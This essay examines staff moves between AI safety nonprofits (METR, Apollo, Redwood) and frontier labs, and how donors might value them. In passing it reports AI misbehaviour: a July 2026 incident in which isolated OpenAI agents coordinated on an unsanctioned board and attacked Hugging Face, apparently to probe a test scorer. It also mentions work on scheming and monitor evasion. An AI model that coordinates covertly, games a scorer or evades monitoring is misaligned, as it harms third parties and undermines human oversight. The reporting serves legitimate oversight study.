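# Staff moves between AI safety nonprofits and frontier labs, and how donors should credit them

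## Who moves between safety nonprofits and frontier labs, and what is in dispute

Researchers who work on AI risks have two main kinds of private employer, frontier labs and safety nonprofits. Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable general AI models. Safety nonprofits are independent organisations, funded mainly by donations, that work to reduce risks from AI. Both need people who can test a model for dangerous abilities or tell whether it is deceiving its users, and such people are scarce. They move between labs and nonprofits, some more than once. Donors to the nonprofits disagree about how to value a move into a lab. Some count it as an achievement of the nonprofit, some as the loss of a good employee, and some as a reason to trust the nonprofit less when it reports on that lab.

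### The organisations

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do without human help and whether they can evade monitoring. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which give it access to their models. METR gets its money from other sources, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

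Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. It dates from mid-2023, going by its *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024), and is no longer simply a nonprofit. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and had raised money from investors to build products for monitoring AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). Philanthropy still supports part of its research and its governance work.

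Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to safely get useful work from AI systems that may be working against their developers. MATS is a training programme that pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors, many of whom work at frontier labs. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body that tests frontier models and does its own safety research. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest sources of grants for AI safety.

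### Kinds of move

An inward move takes someone from a safety nonprofit, a funder or a government institute into a frontier lab. Joe Carlsmith, for example, left the funder Open Philanthropy on 31 October 2025 to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He had worked there since the beginning of 2019 and came to lead the team that examined the beliefs behind its grants, including how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. So inward moves include more than the engineers who train and test models.

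An outward move is one from a frontier lab to a safety nonprofit or another independent body. Joe Benton, who had previously worked at Redwood Research, left Anthropic's safety team for METR at the end of August 2026. He explained why in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026).

Other people move between nonprofits and labs by way of government. From 2017 to 2021, Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and later evaluated frontier models for the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 9 September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was returning to OpenAI as a director, which is not a staff job. According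 to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, Christiano joins the foundation's board and its safety and security committee, and sits on the company's board only as a nonvoting observer.

Christiano also remains a senior adviser at CAISI, where he will stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all model evaluations. This limits his conflict of interest, but it also limits his usefulness to CAISI, because evaluating models was a large part of his government work. The arrangement did not satisfy everyone, and Financial News (2026) reported suspicions that AI companies recruit from government and academia to influence regulation.

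Government service can also follow a career in the labs. Geoffrey Irving led a research team at OpenAI and another at DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the UK institute, as he recounts in *Why I joined AISI*. Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic and at the UK institute before joining OpenAI, according to his MATS mentor profile, *Tomek Korbak*.

In an embedded assessment, outside researchers work inside a lab for a time while remaining employed by an independent body. One METR staff member spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR published the results on 26 March 2026. Later arrangements have been larger. On 16 November 2026, Apollo Research described a pilot at OpenAI that involved six evaluators over four months. Apollo Research argues that external testing means little unless the evaluators have the same access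 as employees. If labs come to agree, embedded evaluators and members of a lab's safety team may do much the same daily work, differing in who employs them and who decides what they may publish.

### A short history

Many of these moves began at OpenAI. Beth Barnes did alignment research there before she joined ARC, the nonprofit that Christiano founded after he left OpenAI. At ARC, she built up a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. The group, ARC Evals, announced in September 2023 that it would become independent, and it renamed itself METR that December. METR is one of the best-known outside evaluators of OpenAI's models.

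A group of OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei, also left and founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as a stated aim. It is now one of OpenAI's main competitors. People who leave a lab over safety concerns sometimes stay in the industry, so the number of such departures is a poor measure of how many researchers independent organisations have gained.

By August 2024, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, Fortune (2024) reported. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on controlling future superhuman systems, went to Anthropic. Miles Brundage left in October, and OpenAI broke up his team, which advised on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune (2024) that he could not speak for everyone who had resigned, but he suspected that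 many shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks. Kokotajlo now sits on the board of Apollo Research, in a seat that allows him to put the mission ahead of other considerations.

In 2026 people moved in both directions. Josh Engels left Google for independent safety research in the same weeks that Benton left Anthropic, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). In the second half of the year, a METR researcher joined OpenAI to study recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers in October.

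These moves are a small part of a much busier job market. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes leading researchers constantly moving between labs. Noam Shazeer, for example, left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. Pay is one reason, and some researchers want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies go public. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those of the top labs, but nonprofits have no shares to offer.

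### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, investigated on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. They took no payment from OpenAI, but the company could redact any non-public information from their report. The report opens with their statement on whether the redactions removed anything important.

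That was an embedded assessment too, and a politically prominent one. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the information that METR and Redwood received. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the incident at the end of the month. Outsiders were now relying on a handful of people from two small organisations for an independent account of events inside a very large company, so it became more important to know where those people had worked and where they might work next. Cotra, for example, who now investigates labs, used to work at Open Philanthropy with Carlsmith, who now works for a lab.

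### What records exist

Nobody keeps a complete register of these moves. One hand-built dataset, no longer maintained, held 105 transitions by 80 people, some of whom had moved more than once.

The remaining evidence is scattered across farewell essays, press reports and staff pages. The essays and press reports tend to cover people who are well known or have a complaint, while an engineer who changes jobs quietly may leave no public trace. Staff pages go out of date. For example, Benton's *About Me* page lists Anthropic as his employer and the MATS page on Korbak lists OpenAI, but both men have since left those companies.

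Even a complete list of moves would leave out people who turned down a lab's offer or applied unsuccessfully. Without counting them and everyone else who stayed, nobody can work out what fraction of a nonprofit's staff a lab could hire away if it tried. The list also wouldn't show what people did after they moved. The known cases are good evidence that each kind of move happens, but not of how common it is.

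### Why donors look at staff moves

A donor to a safety nonprofit is paying to lower the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened, and no instrument measures that chance. If ten years go by without a disaster, the donor still cannot tell whether the grant helped or the danger was small all along. A malaria charity's results are easier to measure, because a donor can count the bed nets it hands out and, given a good trial, estimate the deaths they prevent.

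Donors therefore fall back on visible signs of influence. A lab may adopt a policy that the nonprofit proposed, or let the nonprofit's researchers test a model before release. METR, for instance, helped propose frontier safety policies, in which a company sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, and most major developers now have one. A lab may also hire the nonprofit's staff. A hire is an attractive sign because it is easy to identify and date, and because it shows that the lab values the person enough to pay them a salary. But it achieves what the donor wants only if the new employee changes something the lab does and that change makes a catastrophe less likely.

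One and the same move is open to three readings.

Organisational influence is a change in what a lab does that would not have happened without the nonprofit. On this reading, the person who leaves brings the nonprofit's methods and priorities to the lab. This is a strong claim because it depends on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the grant, the organisation or the move in question. For a staff move, the counterfactual depends largely on the next-best hire, the person who would otherwise have filled the post. If that person would have done the same things, the move has not changed what the lab does.

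A talent pipeline trains and supplies people whom labs then hire, regardless of what those people go on to change. To establish that one exists, a donor need only know where someone trained and where they work now. Its value depends on the organisation. MATS exists to supply the field with researchers. METR needs its staff for its own investigations, so a departure leaves it short-handed even when the person does well at the lab.

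The loss-of-independence reading concerns the nonprofit's own work. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a lab may go easy on it, even for years and without ever receiving an offer. Colleagues who stay at the nonprofit may also find it awkward to criticise a team that a friend has joined. This reading can hold no matter how much good the person does at the lab, because any harm would be to outside scrutiny of the lab.

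An invented case shows how all three can be true at once. Hanna Reyes spends three years at a safety nonprofit, where she designs a test of whether AI agents conceal their mistakes. A frontier lab then hires her to work on monitoring, and within a year she persuades it to run her test on every new model before its staff may use the model. The runner-up for her post, a capable engineer from a computer security firm, had never heard of the test and would have kept the old procedure. Reyes therefore had organisational influence, and the nonprofit can fairly claim some of the credit.

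For four days out of five, though, Reyes maintains monitoring software, which the runner-up would have done about as well. In that part of her job, the nonprofit has served as a talent pipeline, giving the lab a trained employee without changing what the lab does. Six weeks before she resigned, when she was already interviewing, Reyes also reviewed the lab's latest risk report on the nonprofit's behalf. Her draft described one safeguard as inadequate. The published version said that the lab could strengthen it.

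A donor who knew only about the test would want to fund more people like her, but one who knew only about the edited review might stop funding the nonprofit. Most donors would know about neither. They would have read her farewell post, which named her new employer and thanked her colleagues.

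## The case that researchers who join a lab carry influence into it

A frontier lab decides how to train its models, which tests they must pass and when to release them. People who favour moves from nonprofits to labs think it matters a great deal who takes part in these decisions. They argue that labs leave many useful things undone that nobody there opposes, and that someone who arrives already caring about those things will get some of them done. Few of them claim that a safety researcher can change a company's overall direction.

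Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models, made this argument in September 2025 to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He used to assume that if a safety measure would make the company money, somebody was already working on it, and that if it wouldn't, nobody would allow it. He now thinks this is badly wrong, because hardly anyone at a large company has the job of looking for safety measures that nobody is working on, and machine learning staff prefer fixing today's problems to preparing for later ones. If he is right, the next-best hire would often have left this work undone, and the person who does it has changed what the lab does. But Nanda is describing his own employer and job, so he has reason to think well of both.

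### What a mover can carry

Some of what a researcher knows never appears in a paper. Nanda's example is research taste, the judgement of which problem to choose and which experiment would settle it. People acquire taste slowly because a researcher may wait months to learn whether a project was a good idea, while a programmer learns within minutes whether the code works. He therefore advises beginners to rely on a mentor's taste.

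Economists call this tacit knowledge, and there is good evidence that it moves with people. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) summarises research on "learning by hiring", in which firms gain know-how by recruiting engineers from employers who have it. Such moves have changed the direction of firms' technology. According to research reviewed in *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (2024), colleagues learn from the newcomers by working with them, and some of the knowledge is written down.

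But *Finding knowledge paths among scientific disciplines* (2013) reports that firms, when asked how knowledge reached them, rated publications as the main channel. Safety nonprofits publish much of their work, so a lab can get much of it without hiring anyone. A firm that recruits a rival's engineers usually wants what they know, whereas a safety researcher may bring priorities that the lab never asked for.

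A mover can also bring a research agenda. Nanda says DeepMind's safety team is fairly free to choose what it studies, but getting a technique into a product is much harder. The people responsible for the product want to know whether the technique solves a problem they care about, whether it makes the model worse, what it costs to run and how many other teams will have to deal with the new code. Someone inside the lab knows to check how many false alarms a monitor raises on ordinary traffic, a step often missing from academic papers on monitoring. They can also write the code themselves, so a busy engineer only has to accept it.

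The standard fix for a safety problem is to train the model on more examples of good behaviour. Nanda doubts that this would stop a model from deceiving people, and he wants other methods ready before anyone needs them urgently. The agenda a researcher brings to a lab may therefore have no visible effect until long after the move.

Senior researchers help choose their colleagues. Nanda persuaded Josh Engels to leave a PhD a few years early and join his team. By his interviewer's count, about seven of the roughly 50 people Nanda has mentored now do important work at frontier labs. This kind of influence can multiply, but a lab can also lose it when people leave, as Engels did in 2026.

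A researcher at a lab can also help outsiders. Nanda thinks an outside group should aim to convince a lab's safety team, which knows what the product engineers will ask and can test an idea on the company's own models. He praises Redwood and METR for talking to lab staff throughout a project instead of presenting the finished result. A former colleague is an obvious person to call. The contact needn't be senior, and Nanda recommends writing to a recent hire, who will have more time and can pass a promising idea upwards.

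Researchers who join a lab can pass on only some of what they learn there to their old colleagues. Daniel Tan (2026) guesses that labs hold alignment research they can never publish because it is too closely tied to commercial secrets about training. If so, someone who joins a lab will learn things that would help their old colleagues but be unable to tell them.

Researchers may also influence the lab's own decisions. Nanda advises them to become technical advisers whom managers trust, which includes saying when a danger is overblown so that managers listen when one isn't. He credits his manager, Rohin Shah, with making DeepMind safer in this way. Beth Barnes of METR is less hopeful. According to Nanda's interviewer, she thinks many technical people join labs hoping to sway management, but spend their days on research and find that swaying management takes a different skill, talking to everyone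 and building agreement. Nanda partly agreed. He said most of the people who improve safety at DeepMind leave the persuading to a few senior colleagues and produce the evidence and working code those colleagues need. So a junior researcher's influence may depend heavily on whether the lab has a senior colleague like Shah.

*Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings article by a venture capitalist, argues that technical staff hold more power than chief executives because so few people can build frontier models. In the best-known example, OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, and employees forced his return by threatening to leave. This is strong evidence that staff have power, but they used it to overrule the nonprofit board that was supposed to hold the company to its mission, so it is poor evidence that they will use it for safety. *Researchers United?* also concedes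 that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, and that executives control the budgets.

### Ten people at a reluctant company

DeepMind has an established safety team and managers who listen to it. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research considered a much worse case in his January 2025 essay *Ten people on the inside*. He imagines a company in a great hurry, where ten employees take seriously the possibility that the company's own models will work against it. Its leaders occasionally talk about AI risk, but they don't take that possibility seriously.

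These ten have little political capital and can't give anyone orders. The company will keep them only while that is less trouble than firing them. Their safety measures must therefore use few of the company's resources, and Shlegeris sometimes imagines them having 3% of its computing power. The measures must also make almost no work for anyone else, because the company will drop anything that slows other teams down. The ten can build something as complicated as they like within their own team. They can also collect evidence of danger to try to win more support. Shlegeris thinks that ten thoughtful people could reduce the risk from such a company substantially, and that ten is "much better than zero".

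He expects many more worried people to be working outside the company than inside it, and he thinks they should prepare research that the ten can use. He also suggests that if one careless company has a clear lead, more responsible labs behind it might do better to supply it with safety research than to focus on the risks from their own models. On this account, the nonprofit's work and the people inside the company make each other more valuable.

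The argument holds only if the company lets staff act on their own initiative, as many start-ups do, and if there are useful measures that bother nobody. Shah, in a comment on the essay, thought there were approximately none. He later made an exception for after-the-fact checks on the company's own use of its AI, which would disrupt some people's work but probably not much.

Shah also doubted the figure of 3%. Ten researchers out of a thousand are 1% of the staff, and he expected a team whose work the company valued less to get less than its share, perhaps 0.3%. He thought even that would be enough for some useful safety work. Another reader pointed to OpenAI, which had publicly promised 20% of its computing power to the team that Jan Leike co-led. Members of that team resigned in spring 2024, reportedly in part because the team never got the promised computing power. A company that breaks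 a public promise to its safety team seems unlikely to give much to ten people whose concerns it doesn't share.

The ten would have to be the right people, too. Shah expected little from ten safety researchers picked at random, and a defender of the essay agreed that some of them would need unusual political skill. Nanda would only send people to a careless lab if they know how to get things done in an organisation, can work cheerfully with colleagues they disagree with, and can keep their own opinions. He finds the last of these hard, and advises anyone who is no better at it than he is not to join. Even the right ten might fail if the company kept information from them, stopped hiring people who worry about misalignment, or moved its most dangerous project to a small trusted group.

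Shlegeris says his argument does not apply to Anthropic. Many people there would already try to put reasonable safety measures in place, so one more adds far less. He thinks Anthropic might still be a good place to do research that other companies can use. If he is right, a donor who hears that a grantee's researcher has joined a lab should ask which lab. However, his argument is a thought experiment, and he offers no example of a small group that has done what he describes.

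### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith chose the lab where, by Shlegeris's reasoning, one more concerned employee matters least. But he went there for a particular job, working on the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He thought this might be the best way for him to help, and that he would learn a lot from seeing up close what he had written about for years.

Carlsmith begins with a doubt about the job itself. Most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from models that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He gives this some weight, but replies that a model might also cause a catastrophe while following its instructions, that the line between obeying and disobeying is blurred, and that the instructions matter for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

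The rest of Carlsmith's essay, published in November 2025, deals with objections to working at an AI company at all. His best guess is that Anthropic does more good than harm, despite the worry that it speeds up the race to build dangerous systems, because it is unusually likely to share safety research, set good examples for the industry and support sensible regulation. He feels worse about a world without Anthropic, but admits that this comparison may mislead, since Anthropic's staff would be doing something else in that world. He is also wary of counting on Anthropic to do good things that would cripple it commercially. He thinks that a person can do good even inside a harmful organisation, and says he knows people who do.

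Others argue that the priority is to slow or halt AI development, and that this is best done from outside the labs. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important. But he thinks that people must also learn how to make AI safe, which a pause would give them time to do, and that a lab can support restraint by publishing credible evidence of danger. One reader felt that he had overlooked the obvious alternative of working for an international treaty as a lobbyist, diplomat or public advocate.

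He admits he has no real answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. He considers the concern real, and lists groupthink and reluctance to criticise Anthropic among the dangers. He thinks Anthropic is a notably better place to do his particular job, and is "mostly just biting the bullet" on making the concentration worse.

Carlsmith is a prolific public writer, so he settled the rules on speech before he joined Anthropic. The company must approve anything he publishes specifically about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he will keep Anthropic's communications staff informally updated about what he plans to write on AI. These terms are generous, but they give Anthropic a veto over the subject he will know most about. He also expects informal pressure,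 and says he would treat being unable to write as he wants as a strong reason to leave.

He also worries that working at Anthropic will change his mind for bad reasons. His main protection is having already published his core views, so that he and others can see if they shift. He plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with Anthropic, but he doesn't rule out moving closer to his new colleagues' views, since they may turn out to be right. He also means to live so that he could comfortably leave the company or see his shares lose their value.

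Some readers thought this last precaution too weak. One asked why someone who helps evaluate Claude's character would accept shares at all, when he might one day have to conclude that further training was unsafe and lose a fortune as a result. He replied that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the shares would do much to remove it, but that the sum was too large to turn down casually. He wanted to be able to give money away, and also mentioned security, freedom in later career choices and helping his family. He planned to accept the shares for now, keep thinking about it and perhaps give them up later.

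Another Anthropic employee said in the discussion that the value of their shares hardly affected what they argued for inside the company. A reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. This seems right, so an employee's sincere report can't settle the question. Several people thought that friends and colleagues bias a person more than shares do, but a lab employee has both. One argument in favour of owning shares was that colleagues may listen more readily to a call for caution from someone who will also lose money by it.

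Finally, people may take Carlsmith's move as a sign that Anthropic can be trusted. He accepts some truth in this, because he feels better about Anthropic than about some of its competitors, but he wrote the essay partly to limit what people would infer. He puts the chance that the kind of technology Anthropic is building will destroy humanity's future in double digits. He thinks that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race unilaterally. One reader commented that this read like a complete justification for not taking the job, though most people who voted on the comment disagreed.

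Because he is candid, the essay is a valuable record of what he intended. But he wrote it before he started at Anthropic, so it can't be evidence that he has influenced the company.

### What 80,000 Hours advises

Many people considering such a move consult 80,000 Hours. Its current advice is in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which it last revised substantially in August 2024 and which now links to the essays by Carlsmith and Shlegeris. 80,000 Hours considers some lab jobs among the most valuable anywhere, namely safety research, certain governance work, designing the rules for releasing models, and security against theft. It advises against most others, including making models more powerful, marketing, fundraising and sales, unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leadership.

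80,000 Hours says the wish to change a lab's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join, though an employee may become part of the company's conscience. It treats such influence as a bonus for people whose work would be useful anyway. It advises those who join to keep friends outside the company, avoid depending on the salary and be ready to quit. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* in May 2026, 80,000 Hours founder Benjamin Todd also stressed peer effects and the need to keep questioning one's motives.

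The organisation's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The organisation discloses this in a footnote.

80,000 Hours asked 22 experts whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that also make AI more capable, and published the eleven replies in full in *Anonymous advice*. The strongest support for the influence view came from an expert who thought that much of the benefit of safety researchers comes from their influence on the norms of their field and their employer, not from their research. Another said that concerned employees can help build the political will to address safety, but warned that people's values drift and would recommend joining to lobby for safety only to someone taking a very senior post.

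A third expert had noticed that people at labs tend to come to believe that alignment will be fairly easy, and blamed this partly on wishful thinking and conformity. This expert was most enthusiastic about researchers who spend some time in labs and some time outside. Others rejected the whole approach, including one who thought that the harm of hastening dangerous AI completely outweighed any cultural influence a researcher might have on colleagues. The replies show that well-informed people disagree, but a donor can't learn from eleven opinions on a related question how often researchers who join labs change anything.

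More recently, 80,000 Hours has put more weight on influence. Its 2026 page for people at frontier labs, *What should you do next?*, tells them they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI. In one, current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. The other two are Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the widely read forecast *AI 2027*. The page cites both for work they did after leaving OpenAI, so they are better examples of what people can take with them when they leave a lab than of what they can change inside one.

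### When the influence is also the former employer's

If Carlsmith improves the document that shapes Claude, Open Philanthropy might claim some of the credit. It paid him for nearly seven years to work out what he thinks about AI, a chance he says many people in the field wish they had. If his work at Anthropic uses a way of reasoning he developed in those years, the funder helped to produce the result.

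Carlsmith reasons like this when he lists work by two former colleagues among his old team's achievements, because much of the early thinking took place there. Tom Davidson's work on how AI could enable a coup came out through Forethought, which he joined in early 2025. Lukas Finnveden published some of his work after leaving for Redwood that summer. Forethought and Redwood could reasonably list the same work, but the organisations can't each take all the credit for it.

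Publication makes it harder to tell how much influence researchers carry into a lab when they join. Open Philanthropy put many of its reports online, and Anthropic's staff could have read them without hiring anybody. When a lab adopts an idea it could have taken from a report, the nonprofit may deserve credit for the report, but the researcher's move added only what the report could not convey.

A nonprofit that stays in contact with a former employee may have a stronger claim to credit, but only if they exchange something useful. For example, if METR sent a new finding to the researcher who left it for OpenAI in 2026, and the researcher got the company to act on it, METR and the researcher would both have contributed. But METR and Redwood already talk regularly to people at labs, so a donor would need to know whether another contact would also have been able to get the company to consider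 the finding.

Some organisations help people enter the field. Nanda had an offer from a trading firm, Jane Street, when he spoke to an adviser at 80,000 Hours. He was annoyed at being told repeatedly to work on AI safety, but the adviser introduced him to researchers whose work made sense to him. After three internships, he joined Anthropic and later DeepMind. 80,000 Hours can fairly claim some credit for his being in the field, though it taught him nothing about how AI models work internally and played no part in his later research. Carlsmith describes his move as his own decision, so any credit Open Philanthropy claims for his work at Anthropic would have to rest on what he learned from it or what it still sends him.

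## The case that labs absorb talent the rest of the field needs

When a lab hires a safety researcher, that person gives up the work they would have done elsewhere. People who object to moves into labs think this loss is too great. They say that donors find and train researchers, labs hire the best of them at pay no nonprofit can match, and too few critics, evaluators and founders remain outside to keep the labs in check. Even if the researcher does good work at the lab, as Nanda and Carlsmith hope, the objection holds if they would have done more good elsewhere.

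### Donors train, labs hire

It takes years to become a useful safety researcher, and donors pay for part of that time. They fund career advice from organisations such as 80,000 Hours, training programmes such as MATS, and the first jobs in which people learn to run an evaluation or finish a research project. A lab that later hires someone benefits from this spending without repaying it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are rich enough to train safety researchers themselves, so donors may be subsidising them.

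The size of the subsidy depends on what the labs would have done without it. Suppose a donor spends $1 million to train ten researchers, and six of them join labs. If the labs would otherwise have trained six equally good researchers at their own expense, the donor has saved the labs $600,000 and added only four researchers to the field, at $250,000 each. If they would have left those six posts empty, the donor has added ten researchers at $100,000 each, and the only remaining question is whether the six are doing useful work.

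The strength of the subsidy complaint probably varies by lab. The careless company that Shlegeris imagines would not train any safety staff itself, but Anthropic wants such staff and would probably train some if it had to. The complaint is therefore strongest against the kind of lab that safety researchers most like to join.

### What labs can offer

*OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reported that some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year. To stop people leaving for a start-up founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, the company reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and extra shares worth $20 million or more. A $20 million share grant would equal more than a quarter of the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August 2026.

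Those figures date from mid-2025 and describe the most sought-after people in the industry, so they are a poor guide to what a lab would pay a typical METR evaluator. METR advertises competitive base salaries, so the gap between its pay and a lab's may come mostly from the shares labs offer, which a nonprofit could match only with cash.

Labs attract people with more than pay, since well-funded labs also lose staff to one another. Nolan cites a report by the venture capital firm SignalFire, which found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind the ratio was almost eleven to one. Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. Nolan thinks Anthropic's commitment to safety attracted some of the engineers.

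Some critics say that Anthropic earned part of its reputation with promises it later withdrew. Earlier versions of its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause if it could not meet its own requirements. Version 3, released in February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, pushed for the change and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers write.

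A commenter who writes as aysja replied that people had relied on the old commitment when choosing their careers. Karnofsky guessed that this was partly true, but was surprised at how few specifics he had seen about who promised what and who acted on it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes an earlier case in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), where he says many people made major life decisions based on the impression that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. If so, some researchers joined on terms that no longer hold, though nobody has counted them.

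### The loss of critics and evaluators

Lab employees rarely criticise labs in public. Barnes signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left OpenAI, but thinks other pressures do more to keep people quiet. Confidentiality rules cover anything an employee learns at work. Labs can also punish a critic informally, for example by collaborating less on research or making life harder for the critic's friends at the lab. And many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

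Moving to a nonprofit removes only some of this pressure. METR's staff also want to be seen as neutral, and they need labs to cooperate with them. But an outsider who finds a problem in a public model can usually describe it without needing permission from an employer that owns the model.

Evaluators are harder to replace than critics because they must be both skilled and impartial. Karnofsky wants the outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports to have no shares in the company and no other connection that might bias them or appear to, but he says such people could be hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have friends across the AI safety community, and they could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. This is one reason version 3 requires outside review only at a very high level of capability, although Anthropic hopes to arrange regular reviews sooner. As one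 lab employs more of the field, fewer qualified outsiders remain who have no friend or donor on its staff.

Researchers often cite access to models as a reason for joining a lab. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Barnes said she didn't think this mattered much, because labs let METR use their models for free, METR can buy its own computing power, and good open models exist for other experiments. She described evaluators inside labs as always rushing to finish before the next release, while METR can drop a test that seems unimportant and work on something else. Apollo Research's later argument that outside evaluators need the same access as employees suggests she undervalued access. But evaluators can get that access through an embedded assessment, without changing employer.

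### Who has taken people from whom

The most detailed argument about which organisations have absorbed the field's talent took place in the comments under Karnofsky's post. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, started it. He thought around 60% of the field's talent and funding had been redirected into a plan based on if-then commitments, which are developers' promises to slow down if a model reaches some level of danger. METR and Apollo would build the tests, and people in labs and governments would write the promises. Given Anthropic's retreat, Habryka called the plan a huge waste.

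Other commenters disputed his account of the history. One said that interest in testing models came before if-then commitments, and that testing had other uses. Another mentioned research on misalignment, such as Redwood's, that did not depend on the plan, and said that METR and Apollo had moved away from the plan at least a year earlier.

Barnes replied that METR had not consumed much of the community's talent. She thought only two or three of its current employees had been working full-time on technical AI safety before they joined. She keeps track of this when hiring because she doesn't want to pull people away from other good work. She had first made a broader claim, but conceded that it was overstated and narrowed it to full-time roles.

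Another commenter still disagreed. They named 14 METR employees with long histories in the field, including Barnes, and thought these people would probably be working on some related project if METR didn't exist. For example, Ajeya Cotra had worked on AI at Open Philanthropy since at least 2018. Daniel Filan had begun a PhD at an AI safety centre in Berkeley in 2016 and had hosted a podcast on AI risk since 2020. Lawrence Chan had worked at Redwood and ARC, Kit Harris had spent seven years at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, and Megan Kinniment had held research fellowships.

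Barnes went through the names. She counted Chan and, as less typical examples, Filan and herself. She accepted that Cotra's grantmaking might reasonably count, and was unsure about Thomas Kwa, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety nonprofits. She added David Rein, whom the commenter had missed, and considered him the clearest case. Most of the others had been students, grantmakers or generalists. More than one gave up unusually little by joining METR, for personal reasons that she kept private.

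By her own count, then, METR had hired about four experienced technical safety researchers, or six including the doubtful cases, which is more than two or three but still not many. The commenter was counting anyone who would otherwise have worked on AI safety in some form, and METR had hired a good many more people who fit that description.

Barnes then compared METR with Anthropic, where she could think of 30 people with years of experience in technical safety. Of these, 21 had worked on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, among them Jan Leike, Chris Olah and Amanda Askell. The other nine, including Evan Hubinger, Sam Bowman and Fabien Roger, had worked full-time on safety in academia or at nonprofits. She expected to be wrong about roughly two of the 30, and guessed there were about as many again whom she was unsure of or who fitted less neatly.

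One reader agreed that METR had not significantly harmed the supply of technical researchers, but said that Anthropic had harmed it massively. The same reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had done moderate harm, partly offset because many people prefer to live in London. Habryka agreed that METR had taken fewer people than Anthropic or OpenAI, but ranked METR and Apollo next after the labs. Someone pointed out in reply that the UK AI Security Institute is much larger than either. Habryka also guessed, without giving a count, that almost half of the field's safety talent works at Anthropic.

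### What Barnes's list can and cannot show

On Barnes's list, 21 of Anthropic's 30 experienced safety researchers (70%) came from other labs. The other nine include academics as well as nonprofit staff, so at most nine came from nonprofits. This counts against the simple version of the complaint, that Anthropic gets its safety researchers from nonprofits. SignalFire's figures also show people moving to Anthropic from its competitors, though they cover engineers of all kinds.

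Even so, nine people is a large loss for the organisations they left. Barnes estimates that METR employs only about half that many people with that kind of experience. A lab that hires three such people from a nonprofit could end a research programme there while increasing its own staff only slightly.

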